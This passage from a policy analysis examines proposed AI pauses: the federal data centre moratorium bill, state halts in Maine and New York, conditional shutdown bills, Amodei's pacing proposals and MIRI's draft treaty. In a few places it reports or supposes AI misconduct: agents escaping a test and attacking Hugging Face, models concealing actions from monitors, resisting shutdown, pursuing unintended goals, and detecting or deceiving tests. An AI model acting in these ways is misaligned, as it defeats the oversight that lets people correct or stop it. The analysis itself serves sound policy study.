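- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth of AI companies with the public
- ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only with the consent of affected communities

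Even if Congress passed everything on the list, the moratorium would continue unless one of these laws expressly terminated it.

If Congress did nothing, the moratorium would therefore be permanent. Either chamber could prolong it by refusing to pass a replacement, and so could 41 senators by keeping up a filibuster. A President could veto the law that ended it. No court or agency could declare the conditions met and let building resume, so although the bill's sponsors call the ban a moratorium, its end depends on Congress, which often fails to agree.

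The arrangement gives AI companies a strong reason to lobby for regulation, as the Sanders–Casar pause would. But officials could end that pause on their own, whereas ending the data centre halt would require new legislation on several of the most disputed subjects in American politics. A senator might support safety reviews but oppose mandatory union labour, and under the bill the reviews would have to wait for the labour requirement.

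However, the list would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without passing any of the other laws if it could overcome a filibuster and a veto. So the conditions are better understood as the sponsors' terms for a bargain than as legal requirements.

They are also poorly matched to the fear of losing control of AI. The bill's findings quote the 2025 superintelligence statement, but the pause could be lifted without scientific consensus that anyone can control such a system. Approval before release would not cover an agent that a company used only to improve its own models, so data centre construction could resume while that work continued, as long as the products sold to the public had passed their reviews.

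### Weak enforcement

S. 4214 contains no penalties of its own. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but a company that kept building would not face the prison terms or forced dissolution in Sanders's later bill. The government would probably have to ask a court to order the company to stop. That might be enough to halt work on a large building site, where continued construction would be hard to hide.

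The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre. They would have to include water use, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, but not the number of chips or what companies are training on them. Officials could estimate computing power from energy use, but only roughly, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

### What companies could still train

Suppose a company already runs a one-gigawatt site when the moratorium starts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the site has 500,000 chips, which could perform 5 × 10^27 operations in four months. That is 50 times the 10^26 threshold discussed earlier. The freeze would not prevent the company from training models of this size one after another. The company could also move chips from serving customers to training. If it had been using a third of its chips for training, moving the rest could triple the size of its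 next run, although it would lose revenue and might lose customers to competitors.

Better algorithms would then stretch the fixed stock of chips, as Kaplan's figures on Anthropic's models suggest. The effect depends on how fast they improve. Suppose that without a halt the company's computing power would triple every year, and that better algorithms would double the value of each operation every year. The growth rates are invented to show how the two effects combine:

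| After three years | Computing power | Gain from algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 27 times | 8 times | 216 times |
| Halt, but the company may swap in chips twice as fast | 2 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| Halt on new chips as well | 1 times | 8 times | 8 times |

Under the strictest version, the company would make about as much progress in three years as it would make in 14 months without a halt. It would need almost eight years to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in three. On these assumptions, the moratorium would slow development substantially but never stop it. The real delay could be longer, because researchers test new algorithms on the same chips and would have fewer of them. It could be shorter if AI agents found improvements that used very little compute.

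A freeze on data centres would therefore be of some use to legislators who want a few more years for safety research, but it would not reassure anyone who believes that companies can already build a dangerous system with their existing hardware.

The halt would also protect the companies that own the existing data centres. Demand for computing would keep growing while supply stayed fixed, so owners could raise their prices, and new competitors could not build their own sites. The bill would make the existing data centres of "Big Tech oligarchs" more valuable, although Sanders presents it as a way to restrain them.

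### Whether construction would move abroad

An American halt would encourage companies to build data centres elsewhere, so the bill would also restrict exports. The Commerce Secretary would have to block sales of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI use in any country without laws comparable to those the bill lists. The ban would start immediately, before the United States had passed those laws itself. Hardly any country would be exempt. Britain and France, for instance, do not require government approval for AI products in general before release, so neither could import American hardware for new AI data centres.

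*Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, describes the export ban as a way to promote global coordination on safety. A government that wanted American chips would have to adopt similar laws. But it might reasonably resent having to match American rules on labour and community consent as well as on AI. The clause that ends the construction halt would not end the export ban, which would still apply to any country without similar laws.

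The ban would close the easiest route abroad, but it restricts only hardware, so an American company could still rent computing from an existing foreign data centre or send its engineers and model weights to one. How well the ban worked would also depend on whether it covered chips that foreign factories make to American designs. Past American export controls have covered some foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, and officials would probably try to do the same here.

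China makes its own AI chips, and the ban would leave every excluded country looking for another supplier. In the short term, foreign developers would probably lose more computing power than they gained, because American-designed chips are better and Chinese factories could not replace them quickly. Over a decade, the ban could help build the competitor its supporters fear most, and a moratorium that Congress failed to end would allow enough time for that to happen.

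Manufacturers could also stockpile chips, since the bill does not forbid making or buying them. If Congress then lifted the halt, companies could install several years' worth of chips as fast as they could finish the buildings. This is another form of the overhang that Belrose described. The overhang would be smaller if manufacturers cut production for lack of buyers.

### The sponsors' case and the bill's progress

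*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, argues that Congress is far behind in understanding AI and that the halt would "give democracy a chance to catch up". Ocasio-Cortez gave more immediate reasons: surveillance by the immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electricity bills. A construction freeze would help with the bills. But people could keep making deepfakes in existing data centres, so the moratorium would address them only by pressing Congress to pass another law.

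The sponsors also changed their emphasis. In March they wanted to protect "the future of humanity" from harmful AI products. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office in June, replaces that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". But the House and Senate versions of the bill have the same operative provisions, and both still mention humanity's future.

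According to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026), the House bill received its number, H.R. 9442, on 24 June and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee. It had 15 sponsors, all Democrats, five more than on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced it. Sanders was the only sponsor in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026). Neither bill had moved beyond its first committees by the end of August, and there is no sign of a hearing or vote since. On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

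### Maine's veto

State legislators have got much further. Maine's bill, L.D. 307, would have halted large data centre projects for 18 months and set up a council to study their effects. It passed the House by 79 votes to 62, and the Senate enacted it by 21 to 13 on 14 April 2026, according to the Maine State Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026).

Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill ten days later, although she supported a moratorium in principle. She would have signed it if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. A paper mill there that had provided about 22 per cent of the town's tax base closed in 2023. Developers planned to turn it into a $550 million data centre, with more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Town and county officials had written to Mills in support.

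On 29 April the House voted 72 to 65 in favour of overriding the veto, 20 votes short of the 92 required (Maine House of Representatives, *Roll Call No. 828V*, 2026). The bill had passed with well under two-thirds support, so its sponsors needed the governor's support. The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed* reported that the developers could continue after the vote. Mills did sign a separate bill that excludes data centres from a state tax incentive, and she promised to create the study council by executive order.

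Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, welcomed the veto. Its regional director, Ross Connolly, said Mills had "made the right decision", according to Common Dreams. The group opposed the freeze altogether, while Mills objected only to one missing exemption, so a redrafted bill could satisfy her and still face the same opposition from business groups.

### New York's two halts

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026. For one year, it would stop the state's environmental agency from issuing new approvals for data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* notes that the act exempts permit renewals and projects already under construction, which the federal bill would stop. According to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers*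 (2026), advocates had wanted a three-year pause, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the bill a compromise.

The Assembly vote was 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The Senate vote was probably 43 to 17, the count in the legislative record in PolicyRisk's *Enacts the responsible data center development act*, though the Best Law Firms article gives 44 to 16.

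Governor Kathy Hochul had earlier preferred to leave the matter to municipalities, according to Inside Climate News. On 14 July she issued an executive order instead of acting on the bill. The order pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, until officials finish a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities (Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). It sets no deadline, though news reports generally called it a one-year moratorium and Hochul expects the study to take about a year.

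Enforcement is simple because developers need the permit and the environmental agency can withhold it. Projects below the size limit are exempt. Rockland County Business Journal (2026) reports that DataBank planned a 15-megawatt expansion that stayed under the limit even when added to its existing site. The local planning board still unanimously demanded a deeper environmental review, so a town may delay a project that the state exempts.

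The legislature's bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision in early September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). There is no sign that she has signed or vetoed it since. The law firm Hodgson Russ expected a veto by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*). If she vetoes the bill, New York's halt will rest on an order that a governor can withdraw without asking the legislature.

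| Measure | Sites affected | When the halt ends | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 | AI use at scale, or over 20 MW with high-power racks or liquid cooling | When Congress passes the listed laws and expressly ends it | Sent to committee |
| Maine L.D. 307 | Large data centres | After 18 months | Vetoed; override failed |
| New York's Responsible Data Center Development Act | 20 MW or more | After one year | Passed both houses; sent to the governor |
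| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 MW or more | When officials finish an impact study | Took effect on 14 July 2026 |

*New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports proposals for similar halts in at least a dozen states besides Maine and New York. They include Georgia and South Carolina, according to *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Ryan, 2026), and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has also called for limits on data centres. Sanders's office claimed in March that more than 100 local communities had already enacted moratoria. This count comes from a campaigner and does not show how many of those communities had a data centre proposal to stop.

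### Whether halts over electricity and water slow AI

The federal bill's call for safety reviews and its findings on human extinction show that it is aimed at AI itself as well as at data centres. The motives for the state measures are narrower. Mills cited the environment and electricity rates. In *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, King (2026) reports Hochul saying that progress should not bring "a higher utility bill", depleted water supplies or noise.

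New York's exemptions reflect these motives. The order exempts facilities used mainly for research, including Empire AI, a consortium that runs computers for AI research. MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* also lists quantum computing and biomedical research as exempt. A law meant to slow AI would be unlikely to exempt AI research, although a university site is much smaller than the ones companies use for frontier models.

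When New York's legislature passed its bill, 28 big projects totalling 9,682 megawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). At 2 kilowatts a chip, that is enough power for about 4.8 million chips. Developers often request connections for sites they never build, so the halt probably delays far less computing than this.

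A halt in one state may also delay AI development very little, because a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power. A developer refused in New York can apply in Texas or Ohio, so the halt mostly changes where companies build. Moving takes time and money, and it uses grid capacity that another project might have wanted. If a dozen large states adopted halts together, developers might run short of suitable sites, which would slow AI development even though nobody had intended that.

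Halts over electricity can also end without any progress on AI safety. A company can answer the complaint by building its own power station and recycling its cooling water, regardless of what AI it trains there. The US Senate has been moving towards this kind of settlement. At the end of September 2026, a bill on data centres' energy costs fell three votes short of the 60 it needed, with 57 senators in favour and 43 against (Broadband Breakfast, *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes*, 2026). On 9 November, senators voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on a broader energy bill that would make AI companies pay for the power and grid improvements they need. That bill would also speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects (Greenwood, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, 2026). It could give households the protection they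 asked for while letting companies build data centres faster.

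## Conditional pauses: laws that stop development when a stated event occurs

A conditional pause begins only after a stated event, unlike the data centre halts, which begin when the law or order takes effect. A legislator can therefore support a conditional pause without believing that AI is already too dangerous. Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two such bills in July 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model's development if the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The California and New York legislatures had earlier passed bills to ban the release of models posing an unreasonable risk, but neither ban took effect.

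Conditional pauses follow a standard sequence. The legislature defines a trigger, someone determines that it has been met, and an official orders a pause. The company can then challenge the order, which may lapse unless the official renews it.

### Promises to pause

AI companies adopted conditional pauses before any legislature did. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy of pausing if a model became more capable than its safeguards could handle, and other companies followed with similar policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that under such a policy, a company should choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a matching measurable standard of protection. If a model reaches the danger level and the protections fall short, the company should stop developing or deploying it until the protections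 improve.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The scores measure only what companies wrote. A company with a vague policy might still stop in an emergency, but nobody outside the company could use the policy to make it stop.

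Anthropic later loosened its policy. Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors carried on, according to Fortune (2026). His objection is a good argument for a statute, which would bind all American competitors at once. A narrower solution is to let companies stop together without breaking competition law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill that would let them agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models, though it would not require them to.

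### What sets off the pause

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is triggered by events that have already happened. It lists four:

- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
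- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these is very broad. A customer service agent that handed out refunds to improve its ratings would be pursuing an unintended goal. The bill mentions critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings only as examples.

None of the four events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not cover the incident that prompted it. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The drafters could remove this ambiguity by ending the exemption when a system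 leaves its test environment.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is triggered by an "imminent catastrophic risk" and does not require an incident to have occurred. Such a risk is a present or impending one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help someone make or release a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. A failed safety test could be evidence of such a risk.

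Companies would also have to report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control over a frontier model, even if it causes no harm. But a report alone would not justify a halt, so the government might learn of several minor losses of control before it had the power to stop development.

In the UK, Sobel proposed a conditional shutdown power before he presented the superintelligence ban. His amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister order a shutdown on reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* lists 11 supporters, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, plus one independent.

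ControlAI, which worked on the amendment with Sobel, presents the amendment as a possible first legal definition of superintelligence. But the words ControlAI quotes, about AI that can escape human oversight and upend international stability, appear only in a list of subjects for reports due every six months. A minister would not have to prove that an AI had these capabilities to order a shutdown. The emergency power also covers only AI that is available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK, so it would not apply to an unreleased agent that escaped from a laboratory.

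Two older proposals would have the government check AI systems before release. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, developers would have to submit systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. However, a developer that took part could still release a system that did badly in the tests, because the bill does not make release depend on the results. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

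The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill in 2024 that would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most dangerous AI work. The agency would also have had emergency powers to halt projects that turned out to be a major security risk. Because companies would have needed a permit before starting such work, the emergency powers would have been only a backup for projects that officials had already approved or that fell outside the permit system.

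It is unclear whether the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), a Senate bill from July 2026, contains a provision to stop AI development (U.S. Congress, 2026). Its official catalogue entry shows a title and a list of related statutes but no such provision.

### Which companies an order could reach

The Kill Switch Act covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices, but only if the company sells access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that spent billions on research but had no product would be exempt, however dangerous its model was. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could close or widen this gap.

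Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could apply to any developer, regardless of revenue, that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan's figures, this threshold would exclude most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it to keep up with more efficient training. Letting the department lower it too would help considerably.

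### From a finding to an order

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, although an AI system could copy itself or attack a network in minutes.

The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the Commerce Secretary, with help from private inspectors called independent verification organisations. The largest developers would each have to hire one. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), an inspector that determined a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This duty would apply only to inspectors of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion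 in AI spending over three years. The Secretary could act against a smaller company but would have to learn of the danger another way.

The orders would also stop different activities. The actions listed in the Kill Switch Act include cutting off users and shutting a model down, but not halting its training. The Secretary could perhaps argue that the requirement for an order to be "proportionate" permits a halt to training, but a company would have a good case against that. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend "development, deployment, or internal use", in whole or in part. The order would also cover any modified version of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Without that rule, a company could evade a suspension by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

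A FRONTIER order would halt only the models it named, at one company. A competitor with a similar model could continue until the Secretary issued another order. The bill would therefore be much less disruptive than a general pause, but a company that reported a problem might fall behind a competitor that had not looked for one.

The Kill Switch Act would penalize companies up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. That maximum is nearly 15 times the daily AI revenue of the smallest company the act covers. The FRONTIER Act would set a maximum penalty of $10 million per violation per day, with criminal penalties for wilful violations.

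### Appeals, expiry and renewal

A company shut down under the Kill Switch Act would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The shutdown would continue in the meantime, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill names no condition for lifting it, so a company that fixed the fault might still have to wait for the Secretary to agree.

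The FRONTIER Act has much more detailed rules. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company could request a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would require a full written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, as with the emergency directions in the British draft ban, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

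Every order would have to state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those criteria were met or the imminent risk had passed. No court could intervene before a final order, except on constitutional claims. This would prevent a company from using litigation to keep a dangerous model running, but a wrongly accused company could lose more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence.

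NC12 has no time limit either, but a data centre could reopen once the operator had reported the incident and taken measures to prevent another. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If the minister stepped in because an operator had apparently broken the rules, the operator could go to the High Court, which could award compensation; the American bills do not offer this recourse. The minister would have the power only after making regulations to create it, which the amendment does not require. The Commons had not considered NC12 by 3 June 2026, and there is no sign that it has adopted the amendment since.

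### A failed test, followed for six months

Suppose a large AI company is testing an unreleased model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. On day 0, the company's independent inspector finds that the model can take over an electricity grid's control systems without human help, and that the safeguards meant to prevent this do not work. The inspector concludes that the risk is imminent and immediately alerts the Commerce Secretary.

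Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on day 1, without warning the company if there was no time. The order could stop further training and use by the company's own researchers. If the company requested a hearing on day 5, the Secretary would have to decide by day 35, so the model would probably still be suspended on day 30.

If the Secretary upheld the order on day 35, it would lapse seven days later unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on day 40 would expire on day 130. The model would remain suspended on day 180 only if the Secretary found by day 130 that the risk was still imminent. If officials missed either deadline, the company could resume work, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

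The failed test would not trigger the Kill Switch Act, because it took place during structured testing. If the company released the model on day 10 and discovered on day 20 that it had hidden its actions from a customer's monitoring software, that would be a covered incident, and the company would have until day 35 to report it. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown on day 36, the company would have until day 38 to ask for reconsideration and until day 96 to go to court. The order would still be in force on day 180 unless the Secretary or the court had lifted it.

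| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Secretary can suspend training, release and internal use | No power to act on the failed test |
| Day 30 | Suspension still in force while the Secretary considers the appeal | Model on sale; company need not yet report the incident |
| Day 180 | Suspended only if the Secretary renewed the order by day 130 | Shut down, with no end date |

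The two bills might also conflict if Congress passed both. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such action only if it expressly referred to that procedure, and the Kill Switch Act does not. A company facing a shutdown would argue that the order was therefore unauthorised, though Homeland Security could reply that it was responding to a past incident and not an imminent risk. Congress could prevent this conflict by adding a sentence to either bill.

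The Kill Switch Act received its number, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce.

### The prohibitions California and New York passed

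Both states' legislatures tried a simpler design, in which the law itself forbade a release if the risk was too high, without an official having to issue an order. The developer had to judge the risk, and the state's attorney general could sue if the developer misjudged it.

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from biological and other weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million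 in damage.

The California Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and both chambers passed an amended version that August by roughly three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a high-risk setting. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

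Kaplan's figures strengthen Newsom's objection to the size threshold, but they are a better argument for improving the threshold than for having no prohibition. The objection about high-risk settings is weaker, because a model that escapes from a laboratory can do damage before anyone deploys it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act similarly prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22 in June 2025.

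Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it. The text she signed still contained the prohibition, but the amendments removed it before it could take effect. They also lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the act close to California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety policies and report incidents. The New York law therefore requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but does not forbid them from releasing a model whose risk is too high.

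Both prohibitions allowed training to continue, so they were not ordinary pauses on development. But they exempted only work on the model itself and evaluation. Read literally, they would have stopped a laboratory from using a dangerous model to build its successor, which is the work that most worries supporters of a halt. Few people discussed this effect at the time.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this preemption targets laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A revived prohibition on release might survive because it does not clearly fit any of those categories, but a court would probably have to decide.

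### Amodei's speed limit

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law. Amodei rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely.

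Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, explains that under the proposed law, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government could block training that was too risky. This goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* of June 2026, which asked for government power to "block or deter the deployment" of dangerous models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal was weaker still on this point because its evaluator could not block a release.

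Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait a fixed time, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The end of training would trigger the wait, so no official would have to declare a model dangerous. The law would need a measure of "much stronger", and a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Measuring each model against the last one that had completed a wait would prevent that.

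Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving future models. It has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors will always punish caution.

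The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He had read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might reach a critical level within six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, whereas Amodei's proposed law would add between 360 and 540. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

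Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks even 540 days would be too few. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he says that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The length of the wait depends on that assumption. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a fixed period could end before researchers find out.

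Others distrust Anthropic. Karpf points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A law would at least move the decision to public officials, though a company that helped write it could still shape it to suit itself. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a piece in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) writes that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

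### Late tests, reluctant officials and false alarms

A conditional pause works only if somebody detects the trigger in time. This is harder when models recognise when they are being tested, and a model already helping with research inside a company may cause harm before an outsider has examined it. The Kill Switch Act sensibly makes concealment a trigger, but successful concealment would go unreported.

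Supporters can reply that legislators should set the threshold well below the level of real danger. Stelling and colleagues recommend such safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, which would also help them notice problems earlier. Neither measure guarantees that evaluators would find a well-hidden ability.

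Officials might also know of a danger and do nothing, since all three emergency powers allow them to act but do not require it. Shutting down a popular model would anger its users and could cost its developer billions, while nobody would see the disaster that the shutdown had prevented. The Commerce Secretary would be under particular pressure to decide that a risk was not yet imminent, because the department promotes American business.

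The FRONTIER Act's inspectors would face commercial pressure, since the companies they inspect would hire them. The bill requires them to be independent of the industry and lets the government revoke their licences if models they verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The duty to refer an imminent risk within 72 hours makes it harder for a Secretary to claim ignorance later. But a company that suspected its model was dangerous would still have a reason to look less closely, and the bill could work only if inspectors chose their own tests.

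An automatic trigger would reduce this pressure. Amodei's waiting period is automatic, and a law could likewise halt training whenever a model failed a specified test. But a faulty test would halt harmless work, and no official could quickly overrule the result.

False alarms could be common even with a fairly good test. Suppose, using invented rates, that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so fewer than one halt in six would be justified. The same problem arises whenever dangerous models are rare.

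The harm from a mistaken order depends on what it stops. Suspending an unreleased model for a few weeks would mostly harm its developer, while switching off one that hospitals use could harm patients. The Kill Switch Act therefore directs officials writing the rules to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing the system or moving users to an earlier version. NC12 would also let a minister shut down a single AI system, but closing a whole data centre would cut off customers unconnected to the emergency.

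Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, argues that emergency powers could speed up adoption. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", he says in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Customers may well trust a system more if somebody can stop it, but they may trust it less if the government can switch it off by mistake and leave it off indefinitely. That risk is a good reason to add an expiry date to the bill.

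The FRONTIER Act's two stages handle false alarms better. Officials could stop a model quickly on preliminary evidence, then test it again before issuing a final order. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would again flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and about 10 of the 98 safe ones, so most of the longer halts would be justified. It would also clear two dangerous models that the first test had caught. The tests might not be independent, since a model that had learned to deceive one could probably deceive the other.

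## A treaty to halt development everywhere

A national ban binds only the developers within one country's reach. If the United States stopped frontier training, Chinese companies could continue, and a superintelligence built in China could endanger Americans as much as one built at home. The American and British ban bills would therefore commit their governments to seeking an international agreement. Campaigners and researchers have drafted several. The most detailed, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit nearly all frontier training worldwide, possibly for decades. No government appears to have taken up any of these drafts for formal negotiation.

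### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025, a month after the superintelligence statement called for a prohibition, to describe what one could look like in practice.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. These two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and adjust the thresholds, subject to a veto by either country. Its director could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

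The rules for training depend on the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
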